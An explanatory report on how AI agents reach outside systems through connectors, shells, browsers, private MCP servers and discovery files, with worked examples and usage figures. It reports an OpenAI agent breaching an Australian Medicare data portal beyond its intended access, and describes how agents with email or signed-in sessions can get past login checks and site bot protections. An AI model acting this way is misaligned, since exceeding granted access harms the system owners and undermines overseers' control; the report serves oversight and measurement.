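Weights matter much less when one agent can do everything another can and more. An agent that can read and edit a calendar has more reach than one that can only read the same calendar, whatever non-negative weights the operations get. Comparing an agent with its own earlier state is often this simple, because people mostly add tools or widen scopes. The two agents in the example are harder to compare because each can do things the other cannot.

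For hard cases, the weights should depend on the harm a monitor wants to prevent. Under the original rule, the company's bank account counts as much as 64 weather servers. A financial regulator would reject that, because no number of weather servers would let an agent empty a bank account, and would prefer steeper weights or a score based only on the highest-scoring integration. A privacy regulator might care more about the research agent's ten personal accounts and its outside services. Publishing the number of integrations at each level would let both regulators apply their own weights. The research agent would have thirty integrations at 1 point and ten at 4, and the operations agent would have one each at 16, 32 and 64.

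## Reach through shells, code, browsers and computer use

Scoring an integration by privilege and consequence assumes that it connects to a known system, such as a company's bank account. General-purpose tools instead give an agent access to an unconstrained environment. The main kinds are shells, code interpreters, browsers and control of a whole desktop. With a browser, for example, an agent can reach both a bank's website and a hospital's booking page, even if nobody has written an integration for either.

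### How each tool works

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. An agent's shell tool needs only one text input. The model outputs a command, the client runs it and returns whatever it prints, and the model then chooses the next command. On a user's own machine, the agent can start any program the user could, install others, and use the logins those programs have stored. The model can usually get instructions for an unfamiliar program by running it with `--help`.

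A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, often in Python or JavaScript. If a program fails, the model reads the error message and corrects the code. Code can send requests to any API, so to use one the agent needs only its documentation, a credential and a network connection. Many interpreters run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that may have no network connection. Two interpreters can therefore look identical in a tool list even though one can only analyse uploaded files and the other can contact any service on the internet.

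A browser tool loads a web page and gives the model either a screenshot or the page's text with its buttons and fields. The model outputs an action, such as filling in a field, and the tool performs it and returns the changed page. Desktop control extends this to everything on the screen. The model gets a screenshot and outputs mouse positions and keystrokes, so the agent can use programs that have no API or website, such as a clinic's twenty-year-old appointment software.

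### One DNS record, four routes

The Domain Name System (DNS) includes records that link a website's name to the numerical address of the machine that serves it. Anyone who can change such a record can send all the site's visitors somewhere else. Suppose a shop moves its website to a new machine and the owner asks an agent to update the record, which the shop keeps with the internet company Cloudflare.

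**MCP server.** Carey's *Code Mode* describes a Cloudflare server with two tools, `search` and `execute`, neither of which mentions DNS in its name or description. The model writes a short JavaScript program that searches a machine-readable description of Cloudflare's API for DNS record operations. The client sends this program in a call to `search`. The model then writes a second program, sent in a call to `execute`, that finds the shop's record and changes the address. Cloudflare runs both programs in a sandbox. According to Cloudflare's documentation, the code gets a function for making requests but never the credential itself.

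An agent with a shell can use Cloudflare through a command-line program. pkg.go.dev's *Cloudflare CLI* (2026) describes one by an outside developer that lists, creates, updates and deletes DNS records, and keeps the user's login in the operating system's password store. To change a record, the agent runs one command to find it and another to update it. Cloudflare (2026) announced its own program in April, partly because agents are increasingly the main users of its APIs. That program was still a preview at the time, according to heise's *Cloudflare*.

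**Direct API call.** The agent can also write the request itself. It looks up the identifiers of the shop's domain, which Cloudflare calls a zone, and of the record. It then sends the request set out in Cloudflare's *Update DNS Record*, with the new address in the last line:

```http
PATCH /zones/{zone_id}/dns_records/{dns_record_id}
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN

{"content": "203.0.113.20"}
```

Cloudflare's instructions for changing a DNS record on its website are to open the DNS Records page, select Edit on the record, make the change and select Save. An agent can follow the same steps in a browser where the owner has signed in.

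| Route | What the agent needs | Authority it uses | What a count of MCP tools includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | A connection to Cloudflare's server | Permissions the owner approved | The server's tools |
| Command-line program | A shell | The login stored on the machine | Nothing, if the shell came with the agent |
| Direct API call | A shell or a code interpreter | An API token | Nothing, if the tool came with the agent |
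| Website | A browser or desktop control | The owner's signed-in session | At most a general browser or desktop server |

All four routes change the same record, but they need different amounts of authority. The owner can limit an API token to DNS, but a signed-in browser usually lets the agent do anything the owner can do on the website, including things unrelated to the task.

Agents switch between routes in practice. In *Cloudflare CAPTCHA on at least one ampersand*, Willison describes trying to narrow a Cloudflare rule in June 2026 so that fewer searches on his site would trigger a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. He connected the coding agent Claude Code to Cloudflare's MCP server, but as far as he could tell, the server had no tools for viewing or changing the rule. Claude suggested using Cloudflare's API instead. Willison created a token that could read everything but edit only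 his firewall rules, set it to expire the next day, and let Claude Code send the requests from its shell.

The server may have covered the rule. Carey's earlier worked example lists operations from the same family, so the agent may have lacked a permission or searched badly. Whatever the cause, the agent could still reach the system without the integration, because it had a shell and Willison was willing to give it a token.

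### What one more connector adds

Cloudflare's API has more than 2,500 endpoints, each for a particular kind of request. Carey says that the company first built separate MCP servers for individual products and could not keep up. Describing a separate tool for every endpoint would also have taken 1.17 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, while describing the two general tools takes about 1,000. A census could therefore count the same reach as two tools or as more than 2,500, depending on how the developer packaged it.

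The two tools also cover new Cloudflare products automatically. In April 2026 Cloudflare put the size of its API at nearly 3,000 operations. If Carey and Cloudflare counted in the same way, these two tools had gained several hundred operations within months without any change that a count of tools would show. (Cloudflare's current documentation lists a third tool, but it only searches the documentation.)

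What a new tool adds to an agent's reach depends on the tools the agent already has. Suppose an office worker uses 50 systems, and an agent with the worker's signed-in browser can operate 45 of them. Connectors exist for 12 of the 50, and the browser covers 11 of those 12. With both, the agent can act on

45 + 12 − 11 = 46 systems

If an agent already has the 12 connectors, adding the browser lets it reach 34 more systems but raises the count of integrations by only one. Adding all 12 connectors to an agent that already has the browser would raise the count by 12, but the agent could reach only one more system.

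The count and the agent's reach can even move in opposite directions. If the worker's employer replaces the browser with the 12 connectors, the number of integrations rises from one to 12, while the number of systems the agent can reach falls from 45 to 12. An employer might do this for safety, since it can limit each connector to particular operations.

The other 11 connectors don't give the agent access to any new systems, but they return data in a tidy form and may replace a dozen clicks with one call. This convenience affects how often an agent uses a system.

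### How much of the ecosystem is general-purpose

Stein classified each server as narrow-purpose if it gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, or general-purpose if it gives access to an unconstrained one, such as the web. General-purpose servers had 14.3 per cent of the tools but 45.4 per cent of the installs. Their monthly share of installs rose from 41 per cent in November 2024 to 50 per cent in February 2026.

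General-purpose servers stayed at about 21 per cent of published servers throughout, so a count of servers would have missed the shift. A count of tools gives them even less weight. If 21 per cent of Stein's servers have 14.3 per cent of his tools, general-purpose servers have about six tools each and the rest have about ten. A browser needs only a few tools, such as opening a page, clicking and typing, because the variety is in the websites it opens.

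Stein found that 94 per cent of general-purpose server installs were for tools that let agents change things, for example by automating a browser or running code. Among tools that only read data, 95 per cent of installs were for constrained environments. Stein concludes that potentially consequential actions are taking place in the least controlled environments.

The boundary between general and narrow tools is blurred, and human checkers often classified tools differently from Stein's language model. Cloudflare's server is hard to classify because it runs any code the model writes, but only against one company's API. Stein also fitted a curve to the monthly shares to estimate where they would level off. The best estimate was 55 per cent, but the uncertainty range was 50 to 100 per cent, so the curve does little to predict how dominant these tools will become.

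The install figures probably understate how much agents rely on general-purpose tools, because they leave out the shells that come with coding agents. Those shells handled more than a third of the calls in GitHub's logs. But developers often use browser automation to test their own websites, which raises the general-purpose share without giving agents access to anyone else's systems.

More recent installs are consistent with Stein's finding. Three of the ten most-installed listings in AgentMarketIndex's December 2026 ranking (Browser Use, Desktop Commander and SeleniumBase MCP) control a browser or a computer. Together they had 14.0 million installs in 30 days, about 14 per cent of the total, although Browser Use's count is inflated.

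### What stops a general-purpose tool

A browser can open almost any website, but most consequential actions require an account. In its published instructions for agents, the database company Neon tells them to ask a person to log in and never to run the login command themselves, because the command requires a browser. An agent with a browser and the password may get further, but it can't log in if the site sends a code to the owner's phone and the agent can't read it. If the site emails the code instead, an agent with access to the owner's email can get past the check.

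Logins and second checks also mainly protect the start of a session. Once the owner has signed in, an agent using the same browser can usually keep working until the session expires or the site asks for another confirmation.

Some companies have removed the login for new projects. Neon lets an agent create a database without an account, and a person can claim the database later. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Willison, 2026) describes a test of a similar feature that publishes an application for 60 minutes. These features let an agent create something new, but not get into anyone's existing account.

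Many websites try to block bots. In an analysis of 2,874 MCP servers, published by O'Reilly (2025), browser tools were among those with the most stars. The analysis suggests that agents often use a browser because a service has no usable API or restricts access to it, and then run into the website's bot protections. Those protections may cover only one route to a system. In Willison's case, the agent changed a CAPTCHA rule through the API without having to pass a CAPTCHA.

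A website's terms of service may also forbid automated access. The site can close the account of a user who breaks them, but the terms themselves don't stop an agent from clicking a button. A measure of what agents can do should therefore count the site as reachable, while a measure of what companies are likely to deploy might reasonably leave it out.

Agents can also reach systems when security controls fail. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Even a complete inventory of the agent's tools and permissions would have omitted the portal, because such inventories list only the access that people meant to grant.

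### Cost and errors

An agent using a browser may have to read several pages of menus and other text to find something that one API request would return, as O'Reilly's analysis points out. A shell can use far fewer tokens than a long list of narrow tools. In a post from August 2025 included in *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”* (2026), Willison cites an estimate that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools, whose descriptions took up 55,000 tokens, nearly a third of the 176,000 that a typical coding agent had available. GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, took almost none, because the leading models could already use it. Ronacher argues that anyone who tries the same GitHub task with both the MCP server and `gh` will see a similar difference.

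This overhead favors APIs over browsers where an API is available, and shells over long tool lists where agents have a shell. Designs like Cloudflare's, whose tool descriptions take about 1,000 tokens regardless of the API's size, weaken the preference for shells.

Errors matter more on a website because the agent has to take more steps. If each step succeeds with probability *s* and the agent can't correct mistakes, a task with *n* steps succeeds with probability *s*ⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, the four-step DNS change succeeds 96 per cent of the time, but a 50-step task only 61 per cent. If the agent notices and repairs four out of five failures, the success rate rises to 99.8 per cent per step and 90 per cent for the 50-step task. Small improvements in a model's ability to check its own work can bring many more systems within practical reach without adding a tool or server to any list.

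Checking works only if the agent can undo the mistake. An agent that saves the wrong address in a DNS record may take the shop offline before it looks at the result.

How reliable an agent must be depends on who is using it. A customer would not accept an agent that failed two times in five, but an attacker who can make three independent attempts with the same agent would succeed at least once 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). The popularity of browser tools suggests that they work well enough for many purposes, but install counts don't include failures, so they don't measure reliability. Measuring it requires tests that check the outside system afterwards, for example to see whether a record now contains the right address.

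### Agents often choose the connector anyway

Neon's experience suggests that agents still use connectors when they also have general-purpose tools, which they presumably wouldn't do if those tools made connectors redundant. *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026), from the API directory APIs.io, reports figures from "Is MCP good yet?", a post by Neon's Andre Landgraf. The figures compare the growth of Neon's MCP server with that of its command-line program between December 2025 and October 2026.

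| Growth over the period | MCP server | Command-line program |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 79-fold | 21-fold |
| Daily users | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Calls per daily user | 2.2-fold | 0.8-fold |

The last row follows from the other two. Calls per MCP user more than doubled over the period, while use per person of the command-line program fell slightly. The MCP server ended with about twice as many daily users as the command-line program. Given the growth rates, it must have started with about 1.4 times as many.

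This happened even though Neon's own written instructions steer agents towards the command-line program. Landgraf's explanation is that the client shows the model the tools of every connected server, "while a CLI only gets used if the model remembers it exists". (A CLI is a command-line interface.)

Part of the growth comes from people using chat applications, who often can't run a command-line program through them. In October, ChatGPT made 24 per cent of the calls to Neon's server and Claude Desktop made 22 per cent. For these users, the server may be the only practical route, and it adds reach. But coding agents with shells (Codex, Claude Code and Cursor) made another 42 per cent of the calls, and Claude Code alone made 32 per cent of the calls to PostHog's server in one week. These agents could often have used another route.

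An experiment at CircleCI, a company that builds and tests software automatically, comes closer to isolating the agent's preference. In *When MCP is present, it always wins*, Sandoval (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 the address of a failed build and asked it to find the cause. He varied which of three routes were available (CircleCI's MCP server, its command-line program and its API) and whether the prompt told the agent to use the command-line program. The experiment had ten conditions with 27 samples each.

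When the MCP server was available, the agent almost always used it, even when told to use the command-line program. Without the server, it preferred the API. When asked why, the agent said that the API avoided an interactive login and returned structured data, but the command-line program was already logged in and could return the same kind of data. Sandoval then added these two facts and some example commands to the prompt. Without the server, the agent now used the command-line program in every session, up from none, but it still preferred the MCP server when it had one.

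The experiment covers one model, one task and one company's tools, so other agents may behave differently. Even if all 27 results were identical, exceptions could still occur in about a tenth of cases. Still, the experiment fits Landgraf's explanation. It also shows that a connector can change an agent's behaviour without changing what the agent can do, since all three routes led to the same failed build.

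Connectors also affect how much of an agent's activity people can see and control. In a September 2026 comment, Willison wrote that there is almost no reason to use MCP with a terminal agent that has unrestricted internet access. For more cautious setups, he argued, MCP makes it easier to limit which services an agent can use, keep API keys away from it, let users connect accounts and record what it does. A count of connected MCP servers may therefore be a better measure of how much of an agent's activity someone can supervise than of the agent's reach.

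Directories can miss even a heavily used server. APIs.io's own catalogue records that Neon publishes written instructions for agents, but APIs.io had not detected the MCP server those agents were choosing.

### Skills

Written instructions like Neon's, often called skills, tell an agent how to do a particular job with the tools it has, for example which commands to run and what to check before deleting anything. Anthropic declared its skills format an open standard in December 2025 and donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, according to Willison.

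Stein suggests tracking published skills because they could show what people do with general-purpose tools. Installs of a browser server don't show whether agents use it to test web pages or file tax returns. A skill for filing tax returns would at least show that somebody had prepared an agent for that job.

A skill contains no credential, so it can't give an agent authority over a system. It can turn theoretical reach into practical reach, as Sandoval's additions to the prompt did for CircleCI's command-line program. But agents may not follow a published skill, as Neon found when its MCP server outgrew the program its skills recommend.

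Counts of skills would also have many of the weaknesses of server counts. People can copy skills, abandon them or publish several for the same job, and writing a text file is even easier than writing a server. Use would be harder to measure, because an agent may not need to install a skill to use it. Neon, for example, tells agents that can't install its skill to read the file from its website (the later section on discovery files covers how agents find such files).

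### Tools that agents write as needed

An agent that can run code can also write its own tools. Willison wrote in November 2025 that he had replaced most of his MCP use in coding agents with custom shell scripts. These scripts don't need to appear in a registry, whether a user keeps them for months or deletes them after a minute.

Every call to Cloudflare's `execute` tool contains a program that the model has just written. A company's gateway that reads only the tool's name would record `execute` whether the program looked up one DNS record or deleted all of them. A developer can accurately label `delete_event` as destructive, but a label on `execute` can't show whether a particular call is destructive, because that depends on the code it receives.

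Software can also make an ordinary integration look like a general-purpose tool. Carey mentions MCPorter, which converts MCP servers into command-line programs to save tokens. A server used this way is still listed, but the agent's log may show calls to it as shell commands.

As Stein warns, public counts will lose their value if agents write their own tools. This could happen gradually, since an agent might write tools for simple APIs and still use published servers for complicated ones. Counts would then increasingly miss the systems that are easy to connect to.

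A tool that an agent writes for itself usually still needs a credential. In Willison's case, the token's permissions showed that Claude Code could change his firewall rules but not his DNS records, which no list of tools would have shown. They also showed the date when the access would end.

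## Vendor connectors and private servers

Agents also reach systems through integrations that are missing from public registries. AI vendors keep directories of connectors inside their own products, and these overlap only partly with the registries. A company can keep a private registry of the servers its staff may use, and it can run a gateway, a program that checks and records each tool call before passing it on. Companies also write servers for their own databases and back-office systems. Outsiders couldn't use these servers and would have no reason to list them.

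### Vendors' directories

Claude's directory grew about sixteenfold in a year. Anthropic put it at over 75 connectors in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives over 950, and the directory page, *Connectors and plugins*, showed 1,227 in late November 2026. ChatGPT had more than 300 apps at the end of March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026), and almost 900 a month later, according to Modern Retail's *AI Strategies* (2026), which cites the tracking site AppDiscoverability.com for both products.

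| Date | Claude connectors | ChatGPT apps |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | over 75 | – |
| 30 March 2026 | – | over 300 |
| 1 May 2026 | 353 | almost 900 |
| 28 July 2026 | over 950 | – |
| Late November 2026 | 1,227 | – |

The ChatGPT total is probably much higher now, since developers had added more than 500 of those apps in one month. Many of the apps may have had few users. The chief of staff at Alpic, a company that builds apps for both chatbots, told Modern Retail that adoption was "pretty low" and that people didn't know the apps existed. Bloomberg reported that partner companies had limited what their apps could do, so an app may let an agent do much less than the same company's API would.

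Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, reports more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude, about eight times as many as the directory showed that week, but does not define a connector. The figure may include servers that users add by hand, which could be almost any remote server on the internet. It also resembles an older figure from December 2025, the 10,000 active servers for all AI applications given in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*.

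Growth has recently slowed in Claude's directory and sped up in the official registry. Between 1 May and 28 July, the directory gained about seven connectors a day, and from then until late November just over two. Meanwhile, average daily additions to the registry roughly tripled, from 173 to 532. These rates are approximate, because "over 950" is a rounded figure and an outside tracker supplied the count for May. Still, a monitor who followed only one of the two sources would have reached a different conclusion about the trend depending on which it was. The most likely reason for the difference is that developers submit connectors to Anthropic for inclusion in the directory, while registering a server in the official registry takes little effort.

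### Why the totals don't add up

Vendors count different things. According to OpenAI, an app in ChatGPT connects to an outside service, while a plugin can bundle several apps or contain only written instructions and connect to nothing. Claude's directory lists 545 plugins separately from its connectors, but some of those plugins, such as Context7 and Playwright, supply MCP servers. Microsoft's connectors are even harder to compare because they serve its workflow products, Power Automate and Power Apps, as well as the agents that companies build in Copilot Studio.

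Even entries in the same directory can differ greatly in how much they let an agent reach. At least four of Claude's connectors come from one website builder, WeInc, including separate connectors for publishing a site, copying a design and pointing a domain at a page. A single connector from athletedata covers Garmin, WHOOP, Oura, Apple Health and 29 other apps.

Automation companies offer single connectors that reach far more apps. Zapier's connector for Claude reaches over 8,000 apps, according to DirJournal, compared with about 7,000 services and 30,000 tools in 2025. Composio advertises more than 1,000 apps through one connection in its *20 Best Claude Connectors with actual day-to-day value in 2026*. Someone who adds Zapier's connector gains access only to the apps they have accounts with, which may be six of the 8,000.

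The directories also overlap. Google Drive, Slack and Canva are available in both Claude and ChatGPT. Adding the latest figures for Claude, ChatGPT, Zapier and Composio gives about 11,100. Assuming every Claude connector and ChatGPT app leads to exactly one system, the number of distinct systems could be as low as 8,000, if Zapier covers everything the others do, or as high as 11,100, if nothing overlaps. Either way, the sum would be wrong for any single agent, because an agent running in Claude can't use an app that exists only in ChatGPT.

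### How a private server reaches staff

Suppose a tour operator wants its customer-service staff to look up bookings and issue refunds through Claude. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) describes a similar internal server built by GetYourGuide, a travel booking company. It answers questions such as how many people a booking covers and whether the company has already refunded it.

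A developer at the tour operator writes a server with two tools, `find_booking` and `issue_refund`, that send requests to the booking system's existing API. This is a common way to build a server. Nordic APIs reports that 58 per cent of MCP builders in Zuplo's survey of technical leaders were wrapping existing APIs. The code stays in a private repository, and the server runs on a machine inside the company's network.

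Claude calls such servers from Anthropic's cloud, so the company has to make them reachable from outside its network. It can give the server a public address, perhaps behind a firewall that admits only Anthropic's machines. Or it can use an MCP tunnel, which Anthropic offers to some enterprise customers as a research preview. A program inside the company's network opens and maintains an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which carries the traffic, so the firewall never has to accept an incoming connection. Anthropic assigns the tunnel a domain, and the company gives each server its own name within that domain. When an employee asks Claude about a booking, the request travels back along the open connection to a second program, which decrypts it, reads the server name and forwards the request to the right server.

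Next, an owner of the company's Claude account adds the server as a custom connector by entering its name and address and choosing how people sign in. If employees sign in individually, the agent can see only what that employee can see. If the connector uses a shared credential, it reaches whatever that credential can access, according to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*. The owner can also allow `find_booking` while requiring approval for `issue_refund` or blocking it, and employees can't override these settings.

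Employees normally still have to sign in to the connector themselves. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a way to skip this step, which also works for connectors that a company builds itself. An administrator authorises the connector once through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins, and employees get access according to their groups. An IT engineer quoted there says 2,000 employees were connected this way the first time they logged in. Anthropic says that in Claude for Government, an administrator similarly adds a server for the agency's own systems once and chooses which Claude products get it and which tools staff can use.

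Nobody in this process registers the server, publishes a package or submits anything to a directory, so thousands of employees could have an agent that issues refunds without changing any public count. Anthropic handles the requests and says that Cloudflare can't read them. Cloudflare sees the address of the company's machine, the tunnel's domain, and the timing and volume of traffic. Even if Cloudflare counted its tunnels, the total would not give the number of servers, because one tunnel can connect to several.

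### Evidence that private use is large

Jeremiah Lowin, chief executive of Prefect and creator of FastMCP, the leading Python framework for building MCP servers, told Orosz and Nilsson that "Many companies are launching MCP servers, but not publicly." Prefect had expected every company to launch a server for its customers. But Lowin said that about ten public servers had heavy use and many others had almost none, while the typical MCP user was querying their own company's data warehouse.

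Lowin has seen more of these servers than most people, but Prefect sells data-pipeline software to companies, so its customers are the kind of teams that build private servers. Orosz and Nilsson collected accounts from 46 software engineers who use or build MCP servers at work, for a paid newsletter. Many describe internal servers, and many others describe public ones from GitHub, Linear and Figma. The accounts show that private servers were common by late 2025, but they aren't enough to estimate the ratio of private to public use, because the engineers were not a random sample and the article gives no totals for either.

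Lowin's estimate of ten heavily used public servers fits the install data from a year later, in which use was as concentrated as if 15 or 16 servers shared it equally. But his comparison of public and private use, made when Claude's directory had over 75 connectors, may be out of date. By July 2026, millions of people a day were using the servers listed there, according to Anthropic, and Atlassian alone later reported a million monthly users. Private use may have grown just as fast, but no published figure shows it.

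In a survey from early 2026 by Zuplo, which sells software for managing APIs, 72 per cent of nearly 100 respondents expected to use MCP more in the next year, and 63 per cent used it to sync with data sources such as documentation and knowledge bases. The survey is of limited help here because none of the results that Nordic APIs reports separates private servers from public ones. Even for a random sample of 100, each percentage would have a margin of error of up to ten points, and people who answer an MCP vendor's survey are probably keener on MCP than most.

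Logs of tool calls would be better evidence, and companies increasingly have them. Anthropic lets administrators track tool activity across teams through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. OpenAI logs all app calls for enterprise customers. NetFoundry's *Why Claude MCP Tunnel Matters* argues that sending all traffic through one gateway gives a company a clean record of every call, though NetFoundry sells networking software and has an interest in the argument. These logs belong to the customers, and nobody appears to have published totals from them.

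MCP's development kits get 700 million downloads a month, which allows a rough check on how much public listings miss. If each of the 99.1 million installs that AgentMarketIndex measured also downloaded one kit, publicly listed servers would account for about 14 per cent of those downloads. Private servers could account for much of the rest, but the figures don't establish this, because AI applications, public remote servers and automated builds also download the kits.

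### Which way public counts err

Public counts overstate the number of live integrations, since many listed servers don't start or have no users. It is only partly true, though often thought, that they also understate privileged integrations because payroll, customer records and production data sit behind company firewalls.

Many of the most privileged servers are public. Claude's directory includes Zoho Books, which manages a company's accounts; Supabase, which manages databases and the logins to them; and Shopify, which can run an online store. *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Carta, which handles company shareholdings, will soon help Claude draft and issue equity from an uploaded document. A company that keeps its customer records in HubSpot can connect them to an agent through a server that anyone can look up. Outsiders can't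 see the connection itself, meaning the company's account and the credential it has granted.

Private servers can outnumber public ones and still account for little of what agents can reach. Suppose 1,000 companies each connect an agent to their accounts. Nine hundred use one of ten online accounting products, each with a public server, and the other hundred each have their own ledger software and a private server for it. Of the 110 servers, 91 per cent are private, but they lead to only 10 per cent of the ledgers. A public count includes only ten entries for the other 900 companies.

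Some private servers don't give agents access to a new kind of system. One engineer told Orosz and Nilsson that their team uses only internally built servers, including ones for GitHub, Jira, Datadog and Buildkite, because it tailors its use of each service's API. Another company wrote its own server for Rollbar, an error-tracking service, because no official one existed at the time. Other private servers connect agents to unusual systems. An electric aviation company was building one for the old Siemens software it uses to track aircraft requirements. It keeps the server inside a trusted boundary because the data are sensitive.

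Public counts therefore miss privileged connections of every kind. The kinds of system they leave out entirely are mainly those that companies built or heavily customised themselves. The gap may be larger for banks, hospitals and government departments with decades-old software than for a young company that rents all its software.

The private servers in these accounts also read data more often than they change it. Staff use them to query a data warehouse, look up who owns an internal service or check a booking for earlier refunds. Workato, a company with about 1,000 employees, connected Claude to read-only servers, and daily chats rose from 150–200 to around 1,000. (Nordic APIs calls this a 700 per cent increase, but these figures work out to between 400 and 570 per cent.) If the pattern is general, public counts understate the risk of leaks more than the risk of destructive actions. Razorpay,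 a payments company, is an exception because it lets designers and product managers build interfaces with its public server and deploy them with an internal one. GetYourGuide also planned to extend its booking server to "bigger, bolder workflows".

Private servers may also have had better safeguards. Lowin told Orosz and Nilsson that at the end of 2025 most clients didn't support requests for confirmation in the middle of a call, so a company with a public server might have to leave them out. A company that controls both the server and the client could include them. This advantage has shrunk because Anthropic made the feature generally available in Claude in November 2026.

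### Estimating the private part

Only surveys can cover companies regardless of which AI products they use. A useful survey would ask how many private servers (those nobody outside the company can use) a company's agents called last month, and how many of those could change data. Averages from such a survey would be unreliable because a few large companies probably have most of the servers. Suppose 95 per cent of companies have two private servers and 5 per cent have 200. The true average is 11.9, but a random survey of 100 companies would usually include between one and nine of the large ones, so its estimate could be from about 4 to about 20. Sampling large companies separately would help, but respondents would still leave out servers they don't know about, such as one that an analyst runs on a laptop.

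Scans for exposed servers don't require anyone's cooperation, and they find some private servers, such as the 316 that Zhou and colleagues could not get into. But they find only servers that companies have left visible. Addresses in an MCP tunnel accept connections only from Claude, and a firewall that admits only Anthropic's machines has much the same effect. If companies moved their servers behind such protections, scans would find fewer private servers even if the actual number rose.

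Gateway logs would show which private servers agents actually call, how often, and with which tools. A gateway company could publish totals across its customers without naming them. But its customers would probably be larger and more careful than average, and its logs would omit local servers and any remote server that staff connect to directly. It would also be hard to judge a call's importance from its destination unless somebody at the company explained what the server does.

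AI providers are best placed to give an aggregate figure. Anthropic gives developers of listed connectors a dashboard of adoption, errors and use by product, so it has the right kind of usage data. A provider could publish the number of custom connectors with at least one successful call in the past month, the number of organisations using them, and the share of calls that changed something. Claude's permission settings already distinguish read-only tools from those that write or delete, though the distinction may depend on how developers label their tools.

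A custom connector isn't necessarily private, since users can add public servers that are missing from Claude's directory. To identify the private ones, the provider would have to compare connector addresses with the public registries. Servers behind a tunnel are private by design, so counting them would give a reliable minimum for the number of private servers. Adding up several providers' figures would count an internal server twice if staff use it from both Claude and ChatGPT. The totals would also omit companies that run open-weight models on their own machines, and these may include the companies with the most sensitive data.

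Comparing gateway logs with employees' configuration files inside one company would show how many private servers each method misses. Suppose the gateway recorded calls to 40 private servers last month, the configuration files list 30, and 20 appear in both. If the two lists were independent, the company would have about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 private servers, ten of them on neither list. The lists probably aren't independent, because some employees configure a server on their own machine to avoid the gateway. That makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high, whereas comparisons of public directories have the opposite error. Running both checks at a few dozen willing companies would still give the first measured figure for the share of private servers that a gateway records.

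## Discovery files and agent-to-agent endpoints

Companies keep private servers out of sight, but many website owners want agents to find their sites. These owners publish discovery files, which are machine-readable descriptions of what a site offers to agents. Most discovery files are easy to count because they have fixed addresses, so one program can request the same address on millions of sites. The counts are hard to interpret because a site can have a discovery file without letting agents do anything, and agents can also do a great deal on sites that have none.

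### What the files contain

Most discovery files sit under `/.well-known/`, a folder that an internet standard reserves for files that programs look up. In *What Your Agentic Front Door Should Look Like In .well-known*, Lane (2026) tracks 119 addresses there, some of which are not for agents.

An `llms.txt` file gives language models a short description of a site and links to its most useful pages. An API catalogue lists a company's public APIs and links to their documentation. In *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, Jesus and Morrison explain both formats and the MCP server card, which describes a server before a client connects to it. An A2A agent card does the same for an agent that accepts work from other agents.

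| Format | Where it sits | What it contains | What it lets an agent do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `llms.txt` | Top level of the site | A summary and links | Find pages to read |
| API catalogue | `/.well-known/api-catalog` | Links to API descriptions | Find an API |
| MCP server card | Usually under the server's own address | The server's name, version and address | Find a server |
| A2A agent card | `/.well-known/agent-card.json` | An agent's skills and address | Find another agent |
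| WebMCP | In the code of a web page | Functions the page offers | Call those functions while the page is open |

WebMCP is the exception in the last column because it isn't a file. A page's code registers functions with the browser and describes them much as an MCP server describes its tools. An agent in that browser can then call a function such as `add_to_basket` instead of looking for the button. The call runs in the user's signed-in session, so it can have real effects, but the user could usually have done the same thing by clicking.

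The four files do not themselves grant access, so an agent that finds an API or a server through one of them still needs a credential if the service requires one. Lumar's *MCP server card*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, treats a credential inside a server card as a security fault that the owner should fix immediately.

### A short agent card

This card for an invented boat-tour company has only the eight fields that version 1.0 of A2A requires, as listed by Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*:

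```json
{
  "name": "Harbour Tours booking agent",
  "description": "Checks places on boat tours and books them.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {"url": "https://agents.example.com/a2a",
     "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
     "protocolVersion": "1.0"}
  ],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": true},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "skills": [
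    {"id": "book-tour",
     "name": "Book a tour",
     "description": "Reserves places on a tour for a given date.",
     "tags": ["booking", "tours"]}
  ]
}
```

The calling agent's model reads the `name` and `description` to decide whether this agent suits the task. The first `version` is the company's version number for its agent. `supportedInterfaces` gives the address for sending tasks, the message format (JSON-RPC, a common way for one program to call another) and the A2A version.

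`capabilities` lists optional features of the protocol, not what the agent can do for a customer. The feature listed here is streaming, which means the agent can send partial results while it works. The next two lines show that the agent accepts and returns plain text by default.

The `skills` list comes closest to a list of actions. A skill is much vaguer than an MCP tool because it has a plain-language description but no input schema. A caller could write "two places on Saturday morning, please", and the company's agent would work out the rest.

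The card leaves out `securitySchemes`, an optional field that specifies how callers must identify themselves. Authentication is also optional in A2A, so this agent may take bookings from anyone. Another optional field holds a digital signature, which can prove who published the card but not that the agent can book a tour.

### How a scan works

A scan starts with a list of domains. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 36.1 million registered domains from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Cloudflare took the 200,000 most visited domains and removed those that agents have little reason to visit, such as advertising servers. The directory APIs.io used every web address in its catalogue of API companies, which gave 22,341 hosts (full names such as `docs.example.com`).

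The program then requests the fixed address on each domain. It may have to try more than one address, because A2A 0.3 moved the agent card from `/.well-known/agent.json` to its current location. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) found that 15 of APIs.io's 65 cards were still at the old address in July 2026, where a client that follows the current version would not look.

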